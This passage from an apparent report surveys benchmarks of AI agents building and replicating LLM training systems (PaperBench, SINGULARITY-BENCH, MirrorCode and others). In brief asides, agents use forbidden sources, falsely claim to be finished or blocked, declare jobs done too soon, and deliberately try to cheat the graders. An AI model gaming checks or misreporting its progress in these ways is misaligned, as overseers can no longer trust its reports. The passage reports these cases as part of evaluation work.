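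No contest involves pre-training a large language model either. Chen and colleagues also tested their agent on post-training, giving it 24 hours and one A100 to improve small base models on tests such as mathematics and coding. It averaged 30.7, compared with 51.1 for the developers' released versions of those models. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code reached 41.8 with ten hours on an H100. The gap reflects more than skill, because the developers had far more time and compute, but Chen and colleagues' agent still fell well short of them despite winning medals in most Kaggle contests.

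## Can AI rebuild a training method from a published paper?

In a Kaggle contest, the agent can use any method that predicts well. A group rebuilding a pipeline more often needs a particular method from another team's paper, such as a rule for RL updates. If that team never released its code, someone has to rewrite it from the paper's description.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tests how well AI agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The topics range from reinforcement learning to statistical inference, and ICML had classed four of the papers under large language models.

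The agent receives the paper and a page of clarifications from its authors. It must write the code for all the experiments from scratch, plus one script that reruns everything. The researchers then copy its work to a clean machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there, so the agent can't pass off numbers it typed in as results. The agent may browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist that covers the authors' code and any other replication online. The researchers searched the logs of 646 runs, found 10 in which the agent had used a forbidden source, and scored those zero.

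### How 8,316 items become one score

A replication can be half right in many ways, so a simple pass or fail would show little. Together with an author of each paper, the researchers broke the job down into a tree of requirements, called a rubric, which took several weeks per paper. The agent never sees it. At the ends of the branches are 8,316 items, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Every item is of one of these types:

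- **Code written** (3,674 items): the source code appears to contain a correct version of some part of the method.
- **Code runs** (4,076 items): the script actually carried out a given step.
- **Results match** (566 items): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Each item passes or fails. Items and branches also have weights, which reflect their importance to the paper and not their difficulty, and a branch's score is the weighted average of whatever hangs from it. Suppose a paper proposes a new learning-rate schedule, and its rubric has two branches, the method with a weight of 2 and the experiment with a weight of 3:

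| Branch | Item | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Write the new schedule | Code written | 3 | Pass |
| Method | Write the usual schedule, for comparison | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment | Write the training and evaluation code | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment | Train a model with each schedule | Code runs | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment | The new schedule gives the lower loss | Results match | 2 | Fail |

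The method branch scores 100%. The experiment branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%, and the whole replication scores (2 × 100% + 3 × 50%) / 5, or 70%. If the script had crashed before training began, the whole replication would have scored 55%. A grader who looked only at the code would have given 100% in both cases.

The final figure is the average over the 20 papers, so a paper whose rubric has 1,963 items counts the same as one with 69.

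Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so the researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. It grades each item separately after reading the paper and the relevant files, at about $66 per attempt. To check the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers themselves and compared the verdicts using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when the judge passes bad work or fails good work. Overall, o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It did best on whether results match (0.94) and worst on whether the code is right (0.72), probably because a log or a table of results is easier to check than a program the judge can only read.

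### The 2025 results

With 12 hours per paper and one A10 GPU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, the best result in the main experiment. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. The harness, BasicAgent, let models stop early, and every model except Claude often did, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. A second harness, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop and prompted models to take one small step at a time. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4% but Claude's fell to 16.1%, so some of the difference between the models came from how well the harness suited them.

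For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers where someone worked for 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 averaged 26.6%. As on RE-Bench, the agent led at first and the people overtook it later, here after about 24 hours. o1 earned most of its score in the first hour. The people had some advantages, since they worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants.

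The averages hide a steep fall from writing code to getting the paper's results:

| | Code written | Code runs | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Claude's score for code was about 50 times its score for results. People's code score was eight times their results score, so they too usually failed to reproduce the findings in their 48 hours. But they got much further than Claude in running their code. The agents' scripts finished in five and a half minutes on average, well under the 12-hour limit. That is too short for much training on one modest GPU, so most of the scripts had probably crashed or never contained the full experiments.

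In 2025, an agent could write some of the code for a team rebuilding a training method from a paper, but the team would still have had to do most of the testing and debugging.

### From 21% to 93%?

Developers have since published much higher scores, but on PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of the test that counts only the code items. Starace and colleagues released this version because a full evaluation with o1 cost about $8,000 plus grading. It skips running the agent's script, so it needs no GPU, and grading costs about 85% less.

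*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report, gives its model's score as 63.5% on PaperBench Code-Dev. The report's text says only "PaperBench", but the results table and appendix specify Code-Dev. The Qwen team's model card for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched on 3 August (Alibaba, 2026), lists 93.0%, also on Code-Dev according to a footnote.

| Model | Score | Version | Judge | Harness | Runs averaged |
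|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (OpenAI's test) | 21.0% | Full | o3-mini | BasicAgent | 3 |
| o1 (OpenAI's test) | 43.4% | Code-Dev | o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot's test) | 63.5% | Code-Dev | Not named | Not named | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Qwen's test) | 93.0% | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | BasicAgent | 3 |

Neither new score is comparable with OpenAI's 21.0% or with the 41.4% for people. The closest comparison is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, but the judge was different. Code-Dev also depends entirely on the items where o3-mini agreed least with human graders. Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer and may well judge code better, but it could also be more lenient or stricter. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used yet another version of the benchmark, in which agents worked for at most an hour on a smaller set of papers, with o3-mini as the judge.

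Comparisons within one developer's table are safer. Qwen lists 64.8% for its previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading errors could easily explain the new Qwen model's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but not its 28-point gain over Qwen3.7-Max. Moonshot's earlier figures were 47.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 63.7% for GPT-5.2 and 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Within about a year, AI has clearly become much better at writing the code that a paper describes.

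It is harder to say how often that code runs and gives the right results. For o1, Starace and colleagues fitted a line between the two versions of the test:

full score ≈ 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points

On that line, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to roughly 47% on the full test, but this is only a rough guide. The correlation was 0.48, so Code-Dev scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. The line also describes a model that struggled to get its own code to run, and an agent that tests its work as it goes should do much better.

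Some evidence suggests that newer agents do run experiments at length. According to a summary by the website Tabbit, Qwen's release notes say the model spent about 125 hours working on reproducing a paper, writing 7,600 lines of code and going through 33 rounds of GPU training. But this is a single case that the company chose for publicity.

OpenAI has continued testing on a subset of 10 papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and does not let the agent browse the web. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored higher on this subset than any earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower, according to its system card, and GPT-5.2-Codex then set a new high. OpenAI still concluded from this and three other tests that GPT-5.2-Codex was not equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. Several stronger models have followed, so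 that conclusion is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Alibaba has also released the weights of the model behind Qwen3.8-Max, one of the top scorers, so anyone with enough hardware can run it independently. Its 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 2.4 terabytes at one byte each, which would fill the memory of 30 H100s, and running it requires additional working memory. A group planning to train a large model would have that many GPUs, so it could use such a model even if companies that sell access to their own models refused to serve the group.

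### Reproducing known speed-ups

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measures training time instead of relying on a judge's opinion of code, as PaperBench does, and its task is much closer to real pre-training. It draws on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as fast as possible, using one machine with eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of their inventions proved useful far beyond the contest, including Muon, an optimiser that also helps with much larger models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a variant of it.

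The contest had produced 21 successive records, each with a published training script. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent gets the script of one record and has to match the speed of the next. The researchers left out a record whose gain came only from a new version of PyTorch. The agent may get a hint about what the human competitor changed. The hint can be pseudocode (an informal outline of the program), a plain-text description, a miniature paper, or a combination of these. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

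The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

score = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − next record's time)

If the old script takes 300 seconds, the next record 240 and the agent's version 270, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up. An agent that makes the script slower gets a negative score.

Zhao and colleagues tried four models with several search harnesses based on AIDE, for a total of 6,840 runs. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. With hints, and with the harness that did best overall, the averages were:

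| Model | Pseudocode | Plain text | Miniature paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

o3-mini, the strongest model, recovered nearly twice as much from pseudocode, which leaves few decisions open, as from the miniature paper. The other three models' results differed less between those two forms, perhaps because they often failed to write working code from either. More than half of Claude's attempts eventually crashed, and R1 with a single hint often did worse than if it had left the script unchanged.

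Giving the models extra documentation didn't always help. One record relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that may have been too new to appear in the training data of R1 and o3-mini. When the researchers gave the models a blog post explaining the feature with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

The most relevant test for a rebuild is one in which errors could accumulate. The agent normally starts every task from a human's script, but in this test o3-mini had to build each record from its own previous attempt, with all three hints to help. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second (compared with 60% when it started from the human script), and none of the third. A pipeline contains hundreds of such changes, each dependent on the earlier ones, so an agent that gets most of one change right can still fail to rebuild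 the whole pipeline.

All four models date from early 2025. Given how far Code-Dev scores have risen since, current agents would probably recover much more of each speed-up, and they should also be better at noticing when an earlier step went wrong. The benchmark still tests only one short script on one machine. The omissions Zhao and colleagues list include codebases with many files and training across several machines.

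### Had the newer models seen the answers?

The authors' code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought this had probably not affected the models they tested because the papers were so recent, but that argument doesn't work for models trained in 2026. A blacklist keeps an agent away from the authors' repository during the test, and switching off the browser does so more thoroughly, but neither removes what the model learned in training.

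Developers now also collect this kind of material. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot increased the share of code in its training data and added more whole repositories, code reviews, revision histories, and code-related documents from PDFs and web pages. The model probably saw some PaperBench solutions, but the report doesn't list individual repositories, so this can't be confirmed. Speedrun solutions are even more likely to be in training data, because a single public repository contains the records in order, with notes on what changed in each.

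It is unknown how much memorization has inflated the scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The papers' original repositories often cover only part of the method or contain bugs. Most also predate both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, so both models could have seen them, yet the models' scores differ by 28 points. Comparing scores on the 20 public papers with scores on a further set that OpenAI keeps private would be a better test.

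As with the Kaggle results, remembered solutions make the scores less reliable mainly for predicting how well an agent can rebuild a method with no public code, when it has only the description to work from. Inventing a method is harder still, because the agent doesn't have a description either.

### What a paper leaves out

PaperBench gives agents a better description of the method than a published paper usually does. The researchers kept only papers with enough detail to replicate, asked each paper's authors to clear up what remained ambiguous, and put the answers in a page of clarifications that every agent receives. Someone working from an ordinary paper has no such page, and the authors may be unavailable or unwilling to help.

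Starace and colleagues also excluded papers that required training across several machines, depended on closed models, or mainly presented a new software framework. A team rebuilding a training system would need this kind of paper most. The 20 remaining papers describe methods that fit on one machine, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent could rebuild a large training system from its published description.

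The Kimi K2.5 report is one such description, and more detailed than many. It explains how the model is split across the cluster (16 pipeline stages and 16-way expert parallelism, on any multiple of 32 machines) and gives the formula for the RL update. Like the Olmo team's correction, the formula accounts for the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. For each token, Moonshot's code takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the version that generated the answer. If the result lies between two limits, α and β, the token contributes to the update as usual. Otherwise, the code ignores its gradient. A third constant, τ, sets a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version.

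A current agent could almost certainly write working code for this rule, which takes only a few lines. But the report gives no values for α, β or τ where it defines the formula, although Moonshot found the limits essential for keeping training stable. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 125 training runs. Engineers would search more efficiently, and could start from the values in similar public code, but they would still need GPU time to recover the three numbers.

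Other omissions are harder to work around. Moonshot produced many of the example answers for post-training with its own unreleased expert models, so an outsider would first have to build substitutes for them. Moonshot also credits its in-house tools for monitoring and checking data with keeping RL fast and correct, but describes them in only a sentence or two. An agent could write tools for the same purpose, but it would have to work out which faults they need to catch.

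## Can AI build a working training system from minimal code?

Besides individual methods from papers, a group that rebuilds a pipeline needs software that loads data, keeps several GPUs busy for hours and produces a usable model by a deadline. *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026, tests whether agents can build such systems from very little code. Three of its six tasks match the main stages of training, which are pre-training, mid-training and RL. All three use the setup described earlier for the pre-training task, with 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs (newer and faster than the H100), no internet access, and a human-built system for comparison.

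### What the agents had to build

| Task | What the agent starts with | What it has to do | Human-built comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | nanoGPT and 8 million web documents | Train a language model of any design from scratch | The recipe of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in Megatron-LM |
| Mid-training | A small Llama model with a billion parameters, Megatron-LM, and about 700 billion tokens of public data | Choose data and train the model so that it does as well as possible after a fixed RL stage | The data mixture from PRISM, a 2026 study of mid-training, in Megatron-LM |
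| RL | GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, a minimal RL framework, and 655 practice tasks | Build the system that trains the model to work as a coding agent | A published recipe for Miles, an RL framework |

The pre-training score is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 13 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. For the mid-training score, the researchers give every submitted model the same five hours of RL, then average its accuracy on competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science questions, none of which the agent has seen. The RL score is the share of coding tasks the trained model solves, averaged over 73 tasks like the practice ones and 100 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a public test.

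The other three tasks are about running models, not training them. In the serving task, the agent writes an engine that answers requests to a model with 320 billion parameters, and its score is the income the engine would earn at fixed prices. Claude Opus 5.5's engine scored $11.52 per GPU-hour, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used public engine. Six of the 11 agents scored zero, mostly because their engines crashed, ran out of memory or were too slow. In the harness task, Opus 5.5 wrote a coding harness that scored 0.468, compared with 0.438 for Claude Code, but the lead came from a single extra bug fix. In the cluster task, the agent shares 16 GPUs on four machines among 28 models. Opus 5.5 scored 0.510, compared with 0.460 for Nvidia's software.

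### The scores

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 agents, built from seven models and two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Agent | Pre-training (perplexity, lower is better) | Mid-training | RL | Index, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.77 | 0.319 | 0.533 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.33 | 0.178 | 0.530 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.89 | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.80 |
| Best result by any open-weight model | 13.60 | 0.155 | 0.442 | 0.70 |
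| Human-built system | 14.17 | 0.175 | 0.539 | 1 |

The index is the average of six ratios:

index = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆) / 6

Each r is the agent's score on one task divided by the human-built system's score. For perplexity, where lower is better, the ratio is inverted. A failed task counts as zero. For Opus 5.5, the average is (1.11 + 1.82 + 0.99 + 1.41 + 1.07 + 1.11) / 6, or 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60.

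More than half of Opus 5.5's lead over the human-built systems comes from mid-training, and most of the rest from serving. On the other four tasks, its results ranged from 1% behind the human-built system to 11% ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5 also came close to or beat the human-built systems on all three training tasks, but did worse on the other tasks. Running Opus 5.5 on the three training tasks cost about $150 in model fees, plus GPU time.

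The open-weight models did much worse, which matters for groups that can't use the leading companies' models. One of them, Kimi K3, beat the human-built system at pre-training, but none beat it at mid-training or measurably improved the model with RL.

### Pre-training: better choices on slower software

In a run of fixed length, the result depends on how many operations the GPUs perform and on how the agent divides them between a larger model and more text. Opus 5.5 beat the OLMo 2 recipe in roughly these steps:

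1. **Measure the speed of the hardware.** Opus 5.5 timed the GPUs before it settled on a design. GPT-6.1 Sol fixed the size of its model first.
2. **Get compiled kernels to run.** The supplied version of Triton did not support the GB300, so an agent had to patch the compiler. The five agents that did so reached 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each GPU. The five that ran uncompiled code reached 307 to 513.
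3. **Choose the model's size from the measured speed.** With a model of 1.15 billion parameters, the four GPUs processed about 570,000 tokens per second, enough for 21.6 billion tokens in about ten and a half hours. Opus 5 chose 1.44 billion parameters, which slowed it to 457,000 tokens per second and 16.6 billion tokens in all.
4. **Start early.** The main run began after 44 minutes.
5. **Tie the learning rate to the clock.** Large adjustments make fast progress at first but stop the weights from settling, so engineers lower the learning rate towards the end. If the schedule counts steps and the run turns out slower than planned, time runs out while the rate is still high. Opus 5.5 lowered the rate according to elapsed time, in a straight line to zero over the last 40% of the run.

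The size of such a run is easy to work out. Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, and a well-organised agent can train for about 40,000 of them. Four GPUs at about 900 trillion operations per second then perform

4 × 9 × 10¹⁴ × 40,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

GPT-6.1 Sol reached this figure, the highest of any agent. Opus 5.5 reached a lower total, 1.2 × 10²⁰, because it started later and ran its GPUs a little slower, but it trained a better model.

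Opus 5.5's training software ran about half as fast as the human-built system, Megatron-LM, which performed about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on the same four GPUs in the same 12 hours. Megatron-LM trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format that these chips can process up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit formats. No agent trained in FP8, although GPT-6.1 Sol tested it and decided against it. Opus 5.5 still won because it made better use of fewer operations. Zhou and colleagues suggest three likely reasons: a different optimiser, smaller batches that allowed 1.4 times as many updates, and the longer fall in the learning rate.

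Opus 5.5 used the Muon optimiser, a speedrun invention that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 had already adopted, according to METR (2026). The OLMo 2 recipe uses the older AdamW. Part of Opus 5.5's lead therefore comes from newer human research, which it applied correctly. A group rebuilding a pipeline would want an agent to apply recent research in this way. The group could also combine the agent's settings with Megatron-LM, which is public and faster than the agent's software.

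Weak agents were mostly held back by hardware or time limits. Two GLM 5.3 runs trained large models in uncompiled code, so they processed only 6 to 8 billion tokens. MiniMax M3, running in Codex, wrote a malformed command after 53 minutes. The harness treated it as the end of the session, and training stopped before the first checkpoint.

### Mid-training: learning to finish an answer

Scores differ far more for mid-training than for pre-training. RL without mid-training brought the small Llama model to 0.095. The PRISM mixture brought it to 0.175, and Opus 5.5's training brought it to 0.319. The RL stage is short and uses a very low learning rate, so it teaches the model little beyond the form of an answer. Most of the final score depends on what the agent did before RL.

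Opus 5.5 trained the model almost entirely on worked solutions with verified answers. It matched every example to the wording of the RL prompts and the answer format the grader requires, and never split a solution between two training sequences. In its own trials, it noticed that the model was writing complete programs where the grader required a single function, so it added problems that call for a single function. It also tried two ways of lowering the learning rate at the end of training and kept the one that led the model to finish its answers within the 16,384-token limit more often.

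PRISM used slightly more text (14.8 billion tokens, compared with 13.2 billion), but over half of it was ordinary web pages and code, and nobody had adapted this general mixture to this RL stage. On the science questions, no agent's model did clearly better than guessing, and Opus 5.5's whole advantage came from mathematics and programming. The score is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can find out what a training stage needs and prepare data for it, but weaker evidence that it is nearly twice as good at mid-training as PRISM's researchers.

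Three agents made the model worse than it was before training. Some taught it to write long chains of reasoning but not to end them. The model trained by Kimi K3 in Claude Code hit the length limit on 78% of the mathematics problems and got no credit for those. GLM 5.3 in Codex trained its model mostly on programs that read typed input, and the model never produced code in the form the grader could run. Four agents used only 1.7 to 4.2 of their 12 hours because they declared the job done too soon, misread the clock, or ended the session while training was still running.

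### RL: many small updates that have to survive

The RL task demands the most new software. The agent's system has to let the model work through a coding task over many turns, run its commands in an isolated environment, collect the reward and update the weights. Most of the leading agents, and Miles, used versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, each attempt's weight in the update is

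advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If one of four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the GPU time spent. Opus 5.5 therefore gave the model four attempts at each task and continued to eight only if the results were mixed.

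Opus 5.5 used three GPUs to generate attempts and the fourth to train the model. Training fit on one GPU because Opus 5.5 updated only 1.5 billion of the model's 29.9 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all of them would take about 480 gigabytes, more than one GB300 holds. Training 1.5 billion takes 24 gigabytes, plus about 57 gigabytes for the frozen weights at two bytes each. Opus 5.5 sent only the changed weights to the generating GPUs, which took about 0.8 seconds per update, compared with about 21 seconds for Opus 5, which trained every parameter on all four GPUs.

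All three leading agents also dealt with the mismatch between the software that generates outputs and the software that trains the model, which the Olmo and Kimi teams had to correct. Opus 5.5 made 111 updates and submitted the version after the 98th, which it chose by testing on 56 held-out tasks. That version solved 45 of the 73 terminal tasks and 45 of the 100 bug reports. The Miles version, after 108 updates, solved 48 terminal tasks and 42 bug reports, and the untrained model solved 32 terminal tasks and 33 bug reports.

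Most of the weaker agents also built something that ran and submitted a valid model. They failed in ways that no error message revealed:

- **Rounding erased the updates.** BF16, the 16-bit format in which many systems store weights, keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent lie about 0.00012 apart. If an update adds 0.000001, the sum rounds back to the old value, and the weight stays put however often this happens. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where the small changes add up. Kimi K3 in Claude Code restarted each round from a BF16 file and lost almost everything it had learned.
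- **The agent made too few updates.** GLM 5.3 submitted a model after four updates with one harness and two with the other, and MiniMax M3 in Claude Code after three.
- **The export left out trained weights.** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex made a single update, and its export program then dropped the weights it had just trained in the model's expert sub-networks.
- **The training data was out of date.** MiniMax M3 in Codex trained almost entirely on attempts by the original model, and left the results of the model's commands out of the training text. The share of bug reports solved fell from 33% to 9%.

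An experienced engineer would look for such faults by checking that the weights had changed, that the saved file matched the model in memory, and that scores on held-out tasks were rising. Opus 5.5 made checks like these throughout. Zhou and colleagues, who read its logs, list verifying, measuring first, and getting a complete system running early among the habits it showed in every task.

### Does beating the human-built system mean matching engineers?

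The comparison systems are good public software, but nobody tuned them for these tests. OLMo 2's developers wrote their recipe for a far longer run. Zhou and colleagues shortened the run to 12 hours and picked the better of two OLMo configurations. In the shortened run, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, then fell to zero in the last 1.3% of training, whereas Opus 5.5 spent 40% of its run lowering the rate to zero. A competent engineer with a day to prepare would probably have changed the schedule, and perhaps the optimiser. The Miles recipe was for a machine with eight GPUs of another type, and the researchers had to adapt it to four. Opus 5.5 has matched what a team gets by running a published recipe with few changes.

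A human record tuned for one task is harder to match. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the optimiser in a version of the speedrun. Opus 5, which had beaten the OLMo 2 recipe, closed 54% of the gap to the human record in about three days. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% in nearly nine days, making about half of that progress on the first day. Agents have also set records on the main speedrun leaderboard, where METR counted four recent entries that credit AI agents as of April 2026. Current agents therefore do better than an off-the-shelf recipe but, on the whole, somewhat worse than specialists who have competed for months on a single problem.

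Agents also benefit from having a single target. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had ten hours on one H100 to train a base model to score well on a given test. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max brought a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could neglect whatever the test left out, while Google's engineers needed a general-purpose model. Across all the tests, the best agent in the study averaged only 27.9%, and like Chen and colleagues' agent, it fell well short of the developers' versions.

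*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports low scores on pre-training tasks, but these need not contradict the good pre-training results, because even a low score may be a respectable improvement. None of the newer models tested, which include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, averaged more than 6.2%. The score is the share of the gap that the agent closes between a working starting program and a perfect result, such as a loss of zero. No language model can reach zero, because nobody can predict text with certainty. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so OLMo 2's perplexity of 14.17 corresponds to a loss of 2.65 and Opus 5.5's 12.77 to 2.55. If OLMo 2 were the starting point, Opus 5.5's clear win would score about 4%.

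A more serious weakness of *SINGULARITY-BENCH* is that each score comes from one run. Evaluating an agent even once took about 350 GPU-hours. The researchers reran the serving task at different reasoning settings, and the results varied widely. Opus 5.5 beat SGLang in three of five runs. It earned $11.07 per GPU-hour at the second-lowest setting but $7.31 at the next one up, less than SGLang. Results on the training tasks could also change considerably in a second run. The pre-training result is the most reliable because four agents beat the human-built system.

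The RL comparison is also too imprecise to show that the two models are equally good, despite their close scores of 0.533 and 0.539. Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 tasks that the other failed. With only 36 such tasks, even a 24 to 12 split could be due to chance, so the test could miss a real difference of several percentage points.

Cheating is unlikely to explain the scores, because Zhou and colleagues tested their grading system with agents that deliberately tried to cheat, and strengthened it until it caught every attempt.

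Opus 5.5 pre-trained its model at a small scale. Olmo 3's larger model took nearly 9,000 times as much compute, and frontier runs use many thousands of GPUs. Training Opus 5.5's model takes about 18 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what one GB300 has, so the agent could copy the model to each GPU and divide the data among them. It did not have to split a model across machines or recover from a machine failure.

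Agents given "minimal code" still had PyTorch and Triton, and for mid-training they also had Megatron-LM, but without the program that converts its files to the usual public format. Using such a framework is easier than changing it, and agents succeed less often on InfraDev, a benchmark of tasks that change existing frameworks.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are far smaller than real AI development but consider them a useful proxy for the skills involved. That seems right for the skills the tasks exercise, which are planning a run, building the software around it, and noticing when it has gone wrong. A team rebuilding a pipeline for a model with a billion parameters could already give most of the work to an agent like Opus 5.5. The benchmark doesn't show how well agents handle the problems that arise only when larger models are trained across many machines.

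### Going below PyTorch

All the agents in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* relied on PyTorch, which took a large team years to build. In *VibeTensor*, a project at Nvidia, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a replacement for much of it. In about two months, the agents produced the code that stores arrays of numbers, manages GPU memory, calls the right kernel for each operation and computes gradients. People set the goals and priorities but left the testing to the agents and did not review individual changes. The agents kept a change if the program compiled and its results agreed with those of PyTorch or another reference.

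The result has about 64,000 lines of core code, 54,000 lines of tests and 56,000 lines of separate GPU kernels. In three small training runs, including one of a miniature GPT on Shakespeare, the models learned about as well as they did with PyTorch, but training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long. On an H100, one step of the miniature GPT took 81 milliseconds, compared with 14 in PyTorch.

Slow kernels were probably not the main cause. Several of the agents' kernels were faster than PyTorch's, one of them more than six times as fast. Xu and colleagues describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are each reasonable work badly together. For example, the agents had put a single lock on the code that computes gradients to avoid a class of errors. Only one gradient computation could then run at a time, which left the GPU waiting for work.

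Testing the parts separately was not enough to catch one bug. The agents' program reused GPU memory without clearing it when adding up gradients. Each operation passed its own test, but after many training steps the loss began to climb. The agents fixed the bug and added tests that run for many steps. Spreading the work over several GPUs was still at an early stage. With four GPUs, the system processed only 1.7 times as much data per second as with one.

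Xu and colleagues warn against using the software for real work, and a group rebuilding a pipeline would have no reason to, since PyTorch is free and much faster. The project is more useful as evidence of how much system code agents could write without line-by-line review by early 2026, and of where such code tends to fail. Opus 5.5, a later model, can find bottlenecks in a whole serving engine, which suggests that agents have since improved at this kind of problem.

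### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode* tests how large a program an agent can rebuild without reading its source code. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress (Rein, 2026). The two groups published the first results in April. The agent can run the original program and see some test cases, then has to write its own version. Epoch AI counts the attempt as a success only if the output matches the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages, and software for biology.

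In April, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI and METR estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this (axisofordinary, 2026, *Links for 2026-04-12*). By the summer, Opus 4.7 had completed a task with the same estimate in 14 hours for $251. Clark (2026) adds that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% on the benchmark. Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but no model could rebuild the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*).

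An agent's results depend a good deal on its budget. Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it spends $1 to $10, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), whereas one *MirrorCode* run lasted 19 days and cost about $2,600. On the harder programs in the April tests, the agents were still making progress when they reached their limit. A group that has lost its engineers would have good reason to let an agent keep running.

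Rebuilding a training pipeline differs from *MirrorCode* in two ways. First, the agent in *MirrorCode* can run the original program as often as it likes and compare the output character by character. A group without the old team's code has no original to run and would have to judge its pipeline by the models it produces. Second, two correct training programs rarely give identical results, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order, so a small discrepancy can be harmless or the first sign of a bug. *MirrorCode* supports the narrower conclusion that agents can write and organise tens of thousands of lines of code without help when they have a reliable way to check them. Much of a pipeline can be checked reliably, including tokenisers, file converters and data filters.

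### A large model from an empty repository

The largest system that agents have built from scratch comes from Mirendil, a Silicon Valley start-up. In October 2026 it announced that one researcher, working with agents, had started from an empty repository and pre-trained a coding model in three and a half months. Agents did more than 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging, according to a Chinese-language report for DoNews (Yang, 2026). A Chinese-language column on the same site says the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters (Zimubang, 2026). At that size, it is more than 50 times as large as any model an agent trained in the pre-training task of *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, and it cannot fit on a single GPU during training.

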